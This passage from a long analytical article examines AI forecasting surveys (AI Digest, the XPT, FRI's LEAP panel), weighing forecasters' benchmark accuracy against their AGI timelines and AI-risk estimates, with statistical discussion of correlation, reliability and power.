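| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
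| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern grew far less than expected.

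Some of these errors started with the figures in the survey. The organisers gave 35% as the best Cybench score, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The revenue baseline included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give roughly $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and forecasters' underestimate of growth accounts for the rest.

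Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and just over a third did so. On each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, but only 58% did on revenue, where people were clearly too confident.

The remaining questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Resolving the last of these questions involved some judgement. OpenAI changed its rating system during the year, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved, but the final results count it as a yes.

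### Accuracy and the expected date of HLMI

Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores of participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of participants who expected it later. Higher scores are better here, unlike with Brier scores.

| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The people with later dates did slightly better, but a t-test gave a p-value of 0.39. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

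Epoch AI's article gives the approximate range of the scores, −6 to 2, but not the formula. Both groups average close to zero, so the organisers probably scored each forecast relative to the other participants' forecasts. The range extends much further below zero than above it, so a few people did very badly, and the medians are worth checking as well as the means.

The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to +0.24 for the gap in means. With around 190 people in each group, the standard deviation of the scores would be a little over 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a later date would beat a randomly chosen person with an earlier one about 52% of the time, with the interval allowing anything from 47% to 58%. This rules out a large advantage for either group on these five benchmarks in that year.

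Participants with earlier dates tended to predict faster benchmark gains, so unlike much of the XPT, the survey had some disagreement to score. The near tie in accuracy may partly reflect results that fell between the two groups' forecasts. If people with earlier dates had typically forecast 45% on FrontierMath and the others 35%, the actual 40.7% would have left them about equally wrong, while a result of 60% would have favoured the people with earlier dates. The RE-Bench and FrontierMath results were very close to the median forecasts. But the Cybench and OSWorld results were well above the median forecasts, which should have helped the people with earlier dates, and only the SWE-bench Verified result was below. The published averages don't show why the people with earlier dates still didn't come out ahead.

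The comparison also leaves out revenue and public concern. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so people who forecast high benchmark scores probably tended to forecast high revenue and high public concern too. This would have improved their accuracy on revenue and hurt it on public concern. After Epoch AI wrote its analysis, the OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6%. If the published scores use the old figure, correcting them would improve the scores of people who made aggressive forecasts, though a change to one benchmark out of five is unlikely to affect the overall result much.

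### The missing comparison by risk

All of this concerns when forecasters expect HLMI, which doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Someone can expect it in 2029 and think it will go well, or expect it in 2060 and think it will probably be a disaster.

Binksmith and colleagues also collected the data needed to compare forecasters' accuracy by their views on risk. They said their background questions would show whether people with short or long timelines forecast better, and would allow the same comparison between experts and non-experts and between people with high and low estimates of risk. Their May 2025 update charts what the different risk groups predicted, but most of the questions were still open, so nobody could score them. When the results came in, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project reported accuracy by timeline only. No one appears to have published the comparison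 by risk.

Even if someone did, the survey could reveal little about the disagreement in the XPT. At most about 105 of the 421 participants gave a risk of 10% or lower, and very few may have given figures near the superforecasters'. The comparison would mostly be between moderately worried people and very worried ones.

### What the high scores show

The AI Futures Project draws a "naive" inference from accurate benchmark medians to HLMI in 2030. The gap between benchmarks and HLMI weakens this inference, and so does the way the medians became accurate.

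OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported FrontierMath score of about 24% was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered by then. That earlier median turned out to be about 30 percentage points too low, and the median of later answers about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined early and late answers. If the organisers had closed the survey in mid-December, the median forecast for FrontierMath would have been badly wrong, even though respondents' beliefs about HLMI would have been much the same.

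The choice of indicator matters too. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the participants expected, so someone who started from revenue could argue, just as naively, that HLMI will arrive before 2030.

The ranks of the project's own staff are more impressive. Jonas Vollmer finished 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo answered before the o3 announcement and came 8th among the 138 people who did so. Three people picked at random from the 413 would all finish in the top 41 about once in a thousand tries.

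Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation, but several others remain. The three are colleagues who presumably share many views, so one good judgement could have lifted them all. Their organisation helped write the questions, which may have given them a head start in thinking about them. They are also only the staff who agreed to have their names shown. (Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, stayed anonymous.)

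Whatever the explanation, the ranks are better evidence about these three people than about short timelines. If expecting HLMI soon had made them accurate on the benchmarks, the other participants who expected it by 2030 should also have had an advantage, and they didn't.

A forecaster could also rank high and still make large errors. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. Reviewing her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure, which was much the same mistake as respondents made overall.

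She gives a 0.5% chance that humans will irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, someone who said 0% will beat her by 0.000025 on the Brier score. However many people took part, the score would barely distinguish those who take the danger seriously from those who dismiss it.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. Its questions resolve at the end of December. A second year of scores will show whether the people who did well in 2025 do well again. If progress in 2026 is clearly faster or slower than participants expected, the scores will also show whether people with early and late timelines still score nearly the same.

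### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025 and is meant to survey the same people roughly every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been unusually engaged participants in its earlier studies.

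LEAP's experts are more like the people a government would consult than the XPT's experts were. FRI invited top-cited researchers, authors of highly rated conference papers, staff of leading AI companies and prominent economists. However, people with ties to effective altruism were more likely to accept, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Giving them less weight to correct for this did not meaningfully change the group's forecasts.

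Murphy and colleagues present the panel as partly a follow-up to the XPT, in which FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run views. LEAP's participants must answer all or nearly all questions, which makes their scores easier to compare. They forecast each question once, alone, without the XPT's teams and debates. The questions resolve at dates from the end of 2025 to 2040 and beyond, so FRI can score people on the early questions and look at the same people's forecasts on the later ones.

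For many questions, participants give three numbers that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI scores each number with a penalty that depends on the direction of the error. If a participant thinks the outcome y has a chance t of falling below q, the penalty is t(y − q) when y is higher than q and (1 − t)(q − y) when it is lower. Suppose someone is 75% sure that a benchmark score will stay below 20%. The penalty is 0.75 × 13 = 9.75 if the score is 33%, but only 0.25 × 13 = 3.25 if it is 7%, because the person thought a score below 20% was much more likely than one above it. As with the Brier score, people do best on average by reporting what they believe.

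LEAP's long-run questions are mainly about AI's progress and impact. In one, experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them said at least 50%, and another quarter said no more than 10%. No question in the first three rounds was about the chance of an AI catastrophe or of extinction, although FRI plans later rounds on AI harms and safety. For now, LEAP is more useful for testing whether accurate forecasters expect fast progress than whether they expect disaster.

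### The public, divided by accuracy

LEAP has already produced one comparison of accuracy and opinion, but only for the public. To check whether careless or confused answers were distorting the public's forecasts, Murphy and colleagues matched 832 people to their records on 24 questions in an earlier FRI project. The questions were all about events less than six months away, such as how May 2025 would rank among the warmest Mays in the US and where Meta's share price would close that month. They compared the LEAP forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half.

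Murphy and colleagues compared the more accurate half of forecasters with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The two halves' answers were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of these forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. The researchers conclude that neither half systematically expects more progress.

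That is a fair summary of the direction, but the more accurate half did hold different views about AI, in opposite directions on different subjects. The halves differed significantly on 34 of the 68 forecasts, while chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold. The forecasts aren't independent, since the same people answered all of them and some differ only in their date, but that is still a lot of differences.

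According to the paper's appendix, less accurate people tended to expect faster progress on AI-discovered drugs and self-driving taxis, faster growth in AI's electricity use, and a higher chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. More accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. All the rank correlations were between −0.2 and 0.27, so accuracy accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts ranked.

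Carelessness could explain part of this. FRI put AI's share of US electricity use at about 1%, so a person who types 20% without much thought looks like someone who expects rapid progress. But daily use of AI companions also started low, at 6% of adults, and on that question the less accurate people gave lower forecasts. So something else must also contribute, and Murphy and colleagues say they plan to look into it.

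This design avoids a weakness of the AI Digest survey, where a single guess about the speed of AI progress could determine both a participant's score and their date for HLMI. Such a guess doesn't help anyone forecast the temperature in May, though it may help somewhat with Meta's share price. But the test measures general short-run accuracy, and only among non-experts, so it can't show whether the people who forecast AI best share a view of its future, which is the question people usually care about.

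### Early results from the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute wants to answer that question with LEAP's scores. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey run from November 20 to December 20, 2025, its staff say they are keen to find the most accurate forecasters "to see what they believe about other topics".

LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, prompted this remark. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The question can no longer resolve below 33%, so the experts' median for 2026 was at least 19 points too low.

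A reader commenting on the article pointed out that the figure was based on very few problems. The hard set had 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved a different problem, three in total. Each problem counts for nearly seven percentage points, so the median forecast was equivalent to about two problems. The forecast was still wrong, but a miss of three problems is less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

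The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a later round, held from April 20 to May 11, 2026, which also had an early result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the record at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

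The experts' median for LiveCodeBench Pro and the public's median for METR's measure have already proved too low, while the other two METR medians could still turn out too low or too high. These results don't yet show which individuals are good forecasters. As with the XPT's Olympiad question, the earliest results favour people who expected fast progress, because a forecast can prove too low in May, if a record passes it, but can't prove too high until December. If FRI picked its most accurate forecasters from questions like LiveCodeBench Pro, it would mostly be picking those who gave the highest numbers, and they would probably also expect AGI early. It would be fairer to wait for results on the questions where progress was slower than expected, and to include subjects such as adoption and employment as well as benchmarks.

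FRI does not appear to have published an analysis of the panel's accuracy. It expects to test the XPT's findings much more precisely as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

Meanwhile, forecasters' long-run views are changing. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, superforecasters and experts both gave a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters had put its test of advanced AI at 2060, 14 years later than experts did. The definitions and the people differ, so the dates can't be compared exactly, but LEAP also asked the same people in mid-2025 and again nine months later to estimate AI's impact by 2040. They used a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters'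 average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them roughly in half.

Anyone who cites superforecasters' records in support of their long-run views therefore has to say which year's views they mean. The geopolitical records are the same as in 2022, but many superforecasters now seem less sceptical than the group was then. Because LEAP will keep repeating its questions, FRI will be able to check whether the panellists who turn out to be most accurate changed their minds earlier than the others, or in a different direction.

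## How much a weak correlation can rule out

The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between short-run accuracy and long-run views in the XPT, and Epoch AI found none in the AI Digest survey. There may be no relationship, or the studies may have had too few people or too much noise to detect one. The results rule out only correlations large enough that these studies would probably have detected them.

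### The number of people

A correlation r among n people is significant at the 5% level if |r|√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²) is greater than about 2. With 169 people, r has to reach 0.15 in either direction. If accuracy and opinion were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least that strong one time in twenty.

A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time, because sample correlations vary around the true one. To find the smallest correlation a study would detect 80% of the time, statisticians convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3) across samples. The true z must be at least 2.80 standard deviations from zero, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the threshold plus another 0.84 so that 80% of samples land beyond it. With 169 people, the standard deviation is 0.078, so z must be at least 0.217, which corresponds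 to a true correlation of 0.21.

Not everyone answered every question. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a reanalysis of the tournament's data, reports 163 estimates of AI extinction by 2100 and 157 of extinction from any cause. Losing six or twelve people makes little difference to the full sample, but missing answers could matter more in the subgroups, which are much smaller. The table is based on the assumption that everyone counted also has an accuracy score.

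| Sample | People | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, all participants | 169 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| XPT, AI extinction | 163 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| XPT superforecasters, AI extinction | 88 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| XPT, AGI questions | about 45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| XPT AI experts, AI extinction | 29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| AI Digest, benchmarks | about 380 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
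| LEAP, members of the public | 832 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The AI Digest comparison of two groups gave a p-value of 0.39, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.04 between later HLMI dates and better scores, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.14. Dividing people into two groups loses information, since someone who expects HLMI in 2031 counts the same as someone who expects it in 2070. If the dates follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median shrinks a correlation by about a fifth. Correcting for this widens the interval to roughly −0.07 to 0.18.

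### Luck in the accuracy scores

Two equally skilled people rarely get the same score, because part of every score is luck. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in scores between people that reflects lasting differences. It ranges from 0, when the variation is all luck, to 1, when none of it is. Researchers should expect to observe a correlation equal to the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

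Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, and the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.15. A study of 163 people would find a statistically significant correlation slightly less than half the time. With these reliabilities, the true correlation would have to be about 0.45 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

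Those reliabilities are invented, but the number of questions gives a rough idea of which values are realistic. If the average correlation between people's scores on two questions is c, the reliability of their average score on k questions is kc/(1 + (k − 1)c). With 38 questions, a c of 0.01 gives a reliability of 0.28 and a c of 0.05 gives 0.67. FRI could estimate the reliability for the XPT by splitting the resolved questions into random halves and checking whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other.

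This makes it harder to test accuracy on AI alone. With only four questions, a c of 0.05 gives a reliability of just 0.17. Scores on AI questions are probably more strongly correlated than that, and a c of 0.3 would raise the reliability to 0.63. But high reliability would not prove skill, because people could do consistently well or badly on all four questions for a single reason.

### Several questions about one surprise

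When AI improves faster than expected, it tends to do so on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated across models, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. If the surprises on five benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, averaging over them reduces the effect of luck only as much as averaging over about 1.3 independent questions would.

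Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this. The significance tests above account for chance in who took part, but not in how events turned out. With ten thousand participants, researchers could measure precisely who does well in a year of fast progress, but they would still have observed only one such year.

The further benchmark results come out above the median forecast, the more a score rewards a general expectation of fast progress. Suppose the results are s points above the median and one person's forecasts are a points above it. The person's squared error is (s − a)², which equals s² − 2sa + a². The s² term is the same for everyone, and the a² term raises the error of anyone far from the median in either direction. The −2sa term lowers the error of people who leaned the way the surprise went. If s is 20, someone 10 points above the median has a squared error of 100, and someone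 10 points below has 900. If s is 0, they both have 100.

Suppose forecasters' leanings towards fast or slow progress follow a bell curve and nothing else affects their accuracy scores. If progress exceeds the median forecast by one standard deviation of those leanings, leaning towards fast progress has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, compared with zero if the median forecast is exactly right. If the leaning also has a correlation of 0.3 with estimates of AI risk, the surprise alone creates a correlation of about 0.24 between accuracy and those estimates. A study of 163 people would usually find that statistically significant.

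The XPT's AI questions resolved in a period when AI progress surprised forecasters. The AI Digest medians were closer to the outcomes and missed in both directions, so people with early timelines had much less room to outscore others. A near tie between people with early and late timelines is roughly what one would expect in a year like that, even if one group has a much better idea of what will happen in the 2030s.

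Researchers could partly separate skill from a general leaning toward fast or slow progress by subtracting each person's average leaning from their forecasts and scoring what remains. Someone who correctly predicted a larger rise in Cybench scores than other participants did, and a smaller rise in SWE-bench Verified scores, would then get credit whether they expected a fast or slow year overall.

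### Noise in the long-run estimates

People's estimates of small probabilities can change greatly depending on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1-in-X chance". They first saw ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

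The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A percentage scale may pull people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and examples about lightning and presidents may pull them towards tiny fractions. An obvious next test would be to show the rare examples as percentages, and to show only common events to people who answer in odds. Until someone does this, it is hard to say which set of answers is closer to what the public believes, if most people have a definite belief about this.

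If a change of format divided everyone's estimate by the same number, it wouldn't affect a rank correlation with accuracy, because everyone's rank would stay the same. A change that affects some people more than others can alter the correlation. The median estimate of AI extinction among all XPT participants is about 1%, and those participants were far more accurate than the educated public. If researchers pooled the two samples, the less accurate group's estimate would be higher, at 2%, using the public's percentage answers, but about 300,000 times lower than the XPT participants' using the public's answers in odds. Unless the odds format also changed XPT participants' answers by a huge factor, the sign of the correlation would depend on how FRI asked the question.

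Even within the tournament, the correlation depends on how analysts handle the wide spread of answers. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, seven of the 163 people, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of AI extinction at exactly zero. The other answers ran from about one in a hundred billion to about 92%. If analysts correlate the raw percentages, a few very high estimates dominate the result, because half of the participants answered between 0% and 1%. If they take logarithms, the tiniest estimates dominate, and they have to drop the zeros or replace them with an arbitrary small number. They can avoid both problems by correlating ranks instead.

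Questions about timing have a similar weakness. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, used two formats. One asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The formats are logically equivalent, but the choice of format affected the answers to every prediction question. The researchers averaged the results from the two formats.

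### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

A question can also measure something other than the belief researchers want to study. In LEAP's first survey, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. FRI then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

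Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 85% of the panel will recognise it if it happens and 15% will choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%, or 29%. A panellist who trusts the panel completely and gives rapid progress a 29% chance would give the same answer. At least one panellist, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question.

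FRI accepted the point about reporting. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, FRI now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But its researchers defended the question, because the vote will give them an outcome to score and they trust the whole panel's judgement more than any one member's.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The second point seems to make the problem worse, since people who disagree so much about what the scenario describes may choose it for very different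 reasons.

The question was one of 18, so the dispute does little damage to LEAP as a whole. But it makes this question a poor measure of long-run views, because the answers also depend on beliefs about the other panellists and on how people read the instructions. If accurate forecasters also read more carefully, they could give different answers from everyone else without holding different views about AI.

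### Restricted range and missing answers

A correlation also shrinks when everyone in a study is similarly skilled, and superforecasters are similarly skilled because they were selected for their forecasting results. Murphy and colleagues explain that some came from the top 2% of the IARPA tournament and others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

If the correlation in the whole population is r, and a selected group has a fraction u of the population's spread in skill, the correlation within the group is ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²). If r is 0.3 and the group has half the population's spread, that is about 0.16. If superforecasters were the top 2% on a perfect measure of lasting skill, and skill followed a bell curve, they would have a third of the population's spread, and the correlation would be 0.10. They were selected on scores that partly reflected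 luck, so their skill presumably varies more than that.

FRI didn't select its experts for accuracy, but the educated public scored much lower, which suggests that the tournament is missing much of the range of forecasting accuracy. The XPT correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether good forecasters and ordinary people differ in their views on AI risk. This matters less to someone choosing between the tournament's own participants, because they are choosing only from that narrower range.

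Missing answers could bias the result in either direction. The six people who gave no estimate of AI extinction are too few to matter much, but about half of the experts left the tournament. If worried experts who forecast badly were especially likely to leave, worry and accuracy would be positively correlated among those who stayed, even if they had been unrelated at the start. The number of answers in the AI Digest survey also fell, from 380 on RE-Bench to 317 on revenue and on public concern. Any comparison that included the later questions would cover fewer, and perhaps more diligent, people.

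### Differences the studies could have missed

Estimates of AI extinction risk vary so much that even a correlation of 0.15 could correspond to a large difference in risk. Excluding estimates of zero, the 5th percentile of the XPT estimates is about 0.0001% and the 95th is about 37%. On a bell curve, those points are 3.3 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. With a correlation of 0.15, the typical estimate among the most accurate quarter of forecasters would then be more than four times that among the least accurate quarter. With a correlation of −0.15, it would be less than a quarter of that among the least accurate.

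That calculation is rough, because the estimates have a long tail of tiny numbers and vary less near the middle. If we used only the spread above the median, the factor would be a little over two. Either way, the XPT could easily have missed a difference that would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

The tournament would probably have found a difference as large as the one between superforecasters and AI experts, whose medians differed by a factor of about eight. For the most and least accurate quarters to differ by that much, the correlation would have to be about 0.21 on the wider spread and 0.37 on the narrower one. The tournament had close to an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 and would almost certainly have detected one of 0.37. So it is unlikely that people with high scores across all the subjects mostly belonged to one camp and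 people with low scores to the other.

The XPT results rule out almost nothing about accuracy on AI questions alone, and they provide little information about the AI experts as a separate group. With 29 people, even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.37 to 0.37, before allowing for noise. The AI Digest survey gives much tighter limits on how HLMI dates related to benchmark accuracy in 2025, but it covers only one year, which had no consistent surprise, and the published comparison leaves out estimates of risk.

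Noise could still be making the relationship between underlying skill and risk estimates look weaker than it is. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.15, the product of the two measures' reliabilities would have to be 0.09. If the risk estimates had a reliability of 0.8, the accuracy scores would have to have a reliability of about 0.11, which means nearly nine-tenths of the variation in them would be luck. In that case, skilled forecasters might well share a view of AI risk, but the scores from 2022 to 2025 would be a very poor way to identify them.

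## Why accurate forecasters can still disagree about catastrophe

Even if luck played no part in their scores, two equally accurate forecasters could give very different estimates of AI risk. These estimates combine judgements about when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do, and most AI questions resolved so far concern only its arrival.

### Arrival and aftermath

If an AI catastrophe requires advanced AI, the chance of one by 2100 is the chance that advanced AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that it does. Suppose Clara and David both give arrival an 80% chance, but Clara puts the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 0.5% and David puts it at 15%. Their totals are 0.4% and 12%, and the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from their estimates of the chance of catastrophe given arrival.

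Suppose AI makes rapid progress on benchmarks, Clara and David both forecast it perfectly, and both raise their chance of arrival to 95%. Their totals become 0.475% and 14.25%. David's is still thirty times Clara's, and the gap has grown from 11.6 to about 13.8 percentage points. Clara's total can't exceed 0.5% unless she changes her mind about what advanced AI would do, and a mathematics benchmark score gives her little reason to do that.

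Real forecasters look rather like this. In FRI's survey after the XPT, about four-fifths of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction remained when everyone assumed AGI by 2070, measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add instead of multiplying. (Medians of separate questions don't combine exactly, so this is rough.)

The factors aren't fully independent. AI that arrives in 2030 has seventy years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AI that arrives in 2090 has ten. Someone who thinks fast progress leaves too little time for safety research should also raise the second factor after a year of fast progress. But that increase depends on the person's theory of why speed is dangerous, which the benchmark results don't test.

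### Benchmark gains and the date of arrival

Benchmarks are only a rough guide even to the first factor. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when the two compared views, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference is how far they treat benchmark gains as a sign of progress towards general capability.

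If both forecasters had predicted 41% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, they would have earned the same excellent accuracy score, and neither would have had a reason to change his date.

There are decent reasons to doubt that short-run accuracy predicts long-run views. By the end of 2025, the best RE-Bench score was above the human experts' baseline. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A forecaster could accept the score and still think that AI is far from replacing a researcher.

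Questions about how useful AI is might separate people like Lifland and Erdil better. The article quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. AI companies' revenue grew about 4.8 times in 2025, which is some evidence against his claim about usefulness.

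### What the two camps disagreed about in 2023

FRI examined the second factor more directly in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

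Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political and public response to AI risk rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

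FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how much forecasters in general disagree. But the project can show why the gap persisted. Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did, although some participants still felt misunderstood. The severe definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, a ratio of 32, compared with roughly 170 under the severe definition.

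Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median was 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, a larger version of the disagreement between Clara and David.

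A more demanding definition of advanced AI is AI that has displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Most of the sceptics therefore don't expect it this century, so part of the disagreement is again about the first factor, whether advanced AI arrives. The groups probably also disagree about the risk if it does. If catastrophe required displacement, and the sceptics gave displacement by 2100 a 10% chance (an invented figure), their estimate for catastrophe given displacement would be 1.2%, while the concerned group's would be at least 20%.

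The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction caused by AI, misaligned AI halving the population, and human well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium.

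This is common ground, but the question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period. A constant annual risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 is far lower, so a large part of their 30% evidently comes from milder outcomes or later centuries.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to different expectations about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. The two groups formed these expectations from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans' arrival was to large mammals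 on most continents. They also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did.

Someone could forecast benchmarks very well from either starting point. The dispute over how far to trust theoretical arguments may be easier to make progress on, because people make such arguments about many subjects, and some of the resulting predictions have already come true or failed. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether trust in such arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy.

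### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants' main task was to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their risk estimates. They and the FRI team produced about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten minutes each. It developed four in more detail and suggested spending about an hour on them.

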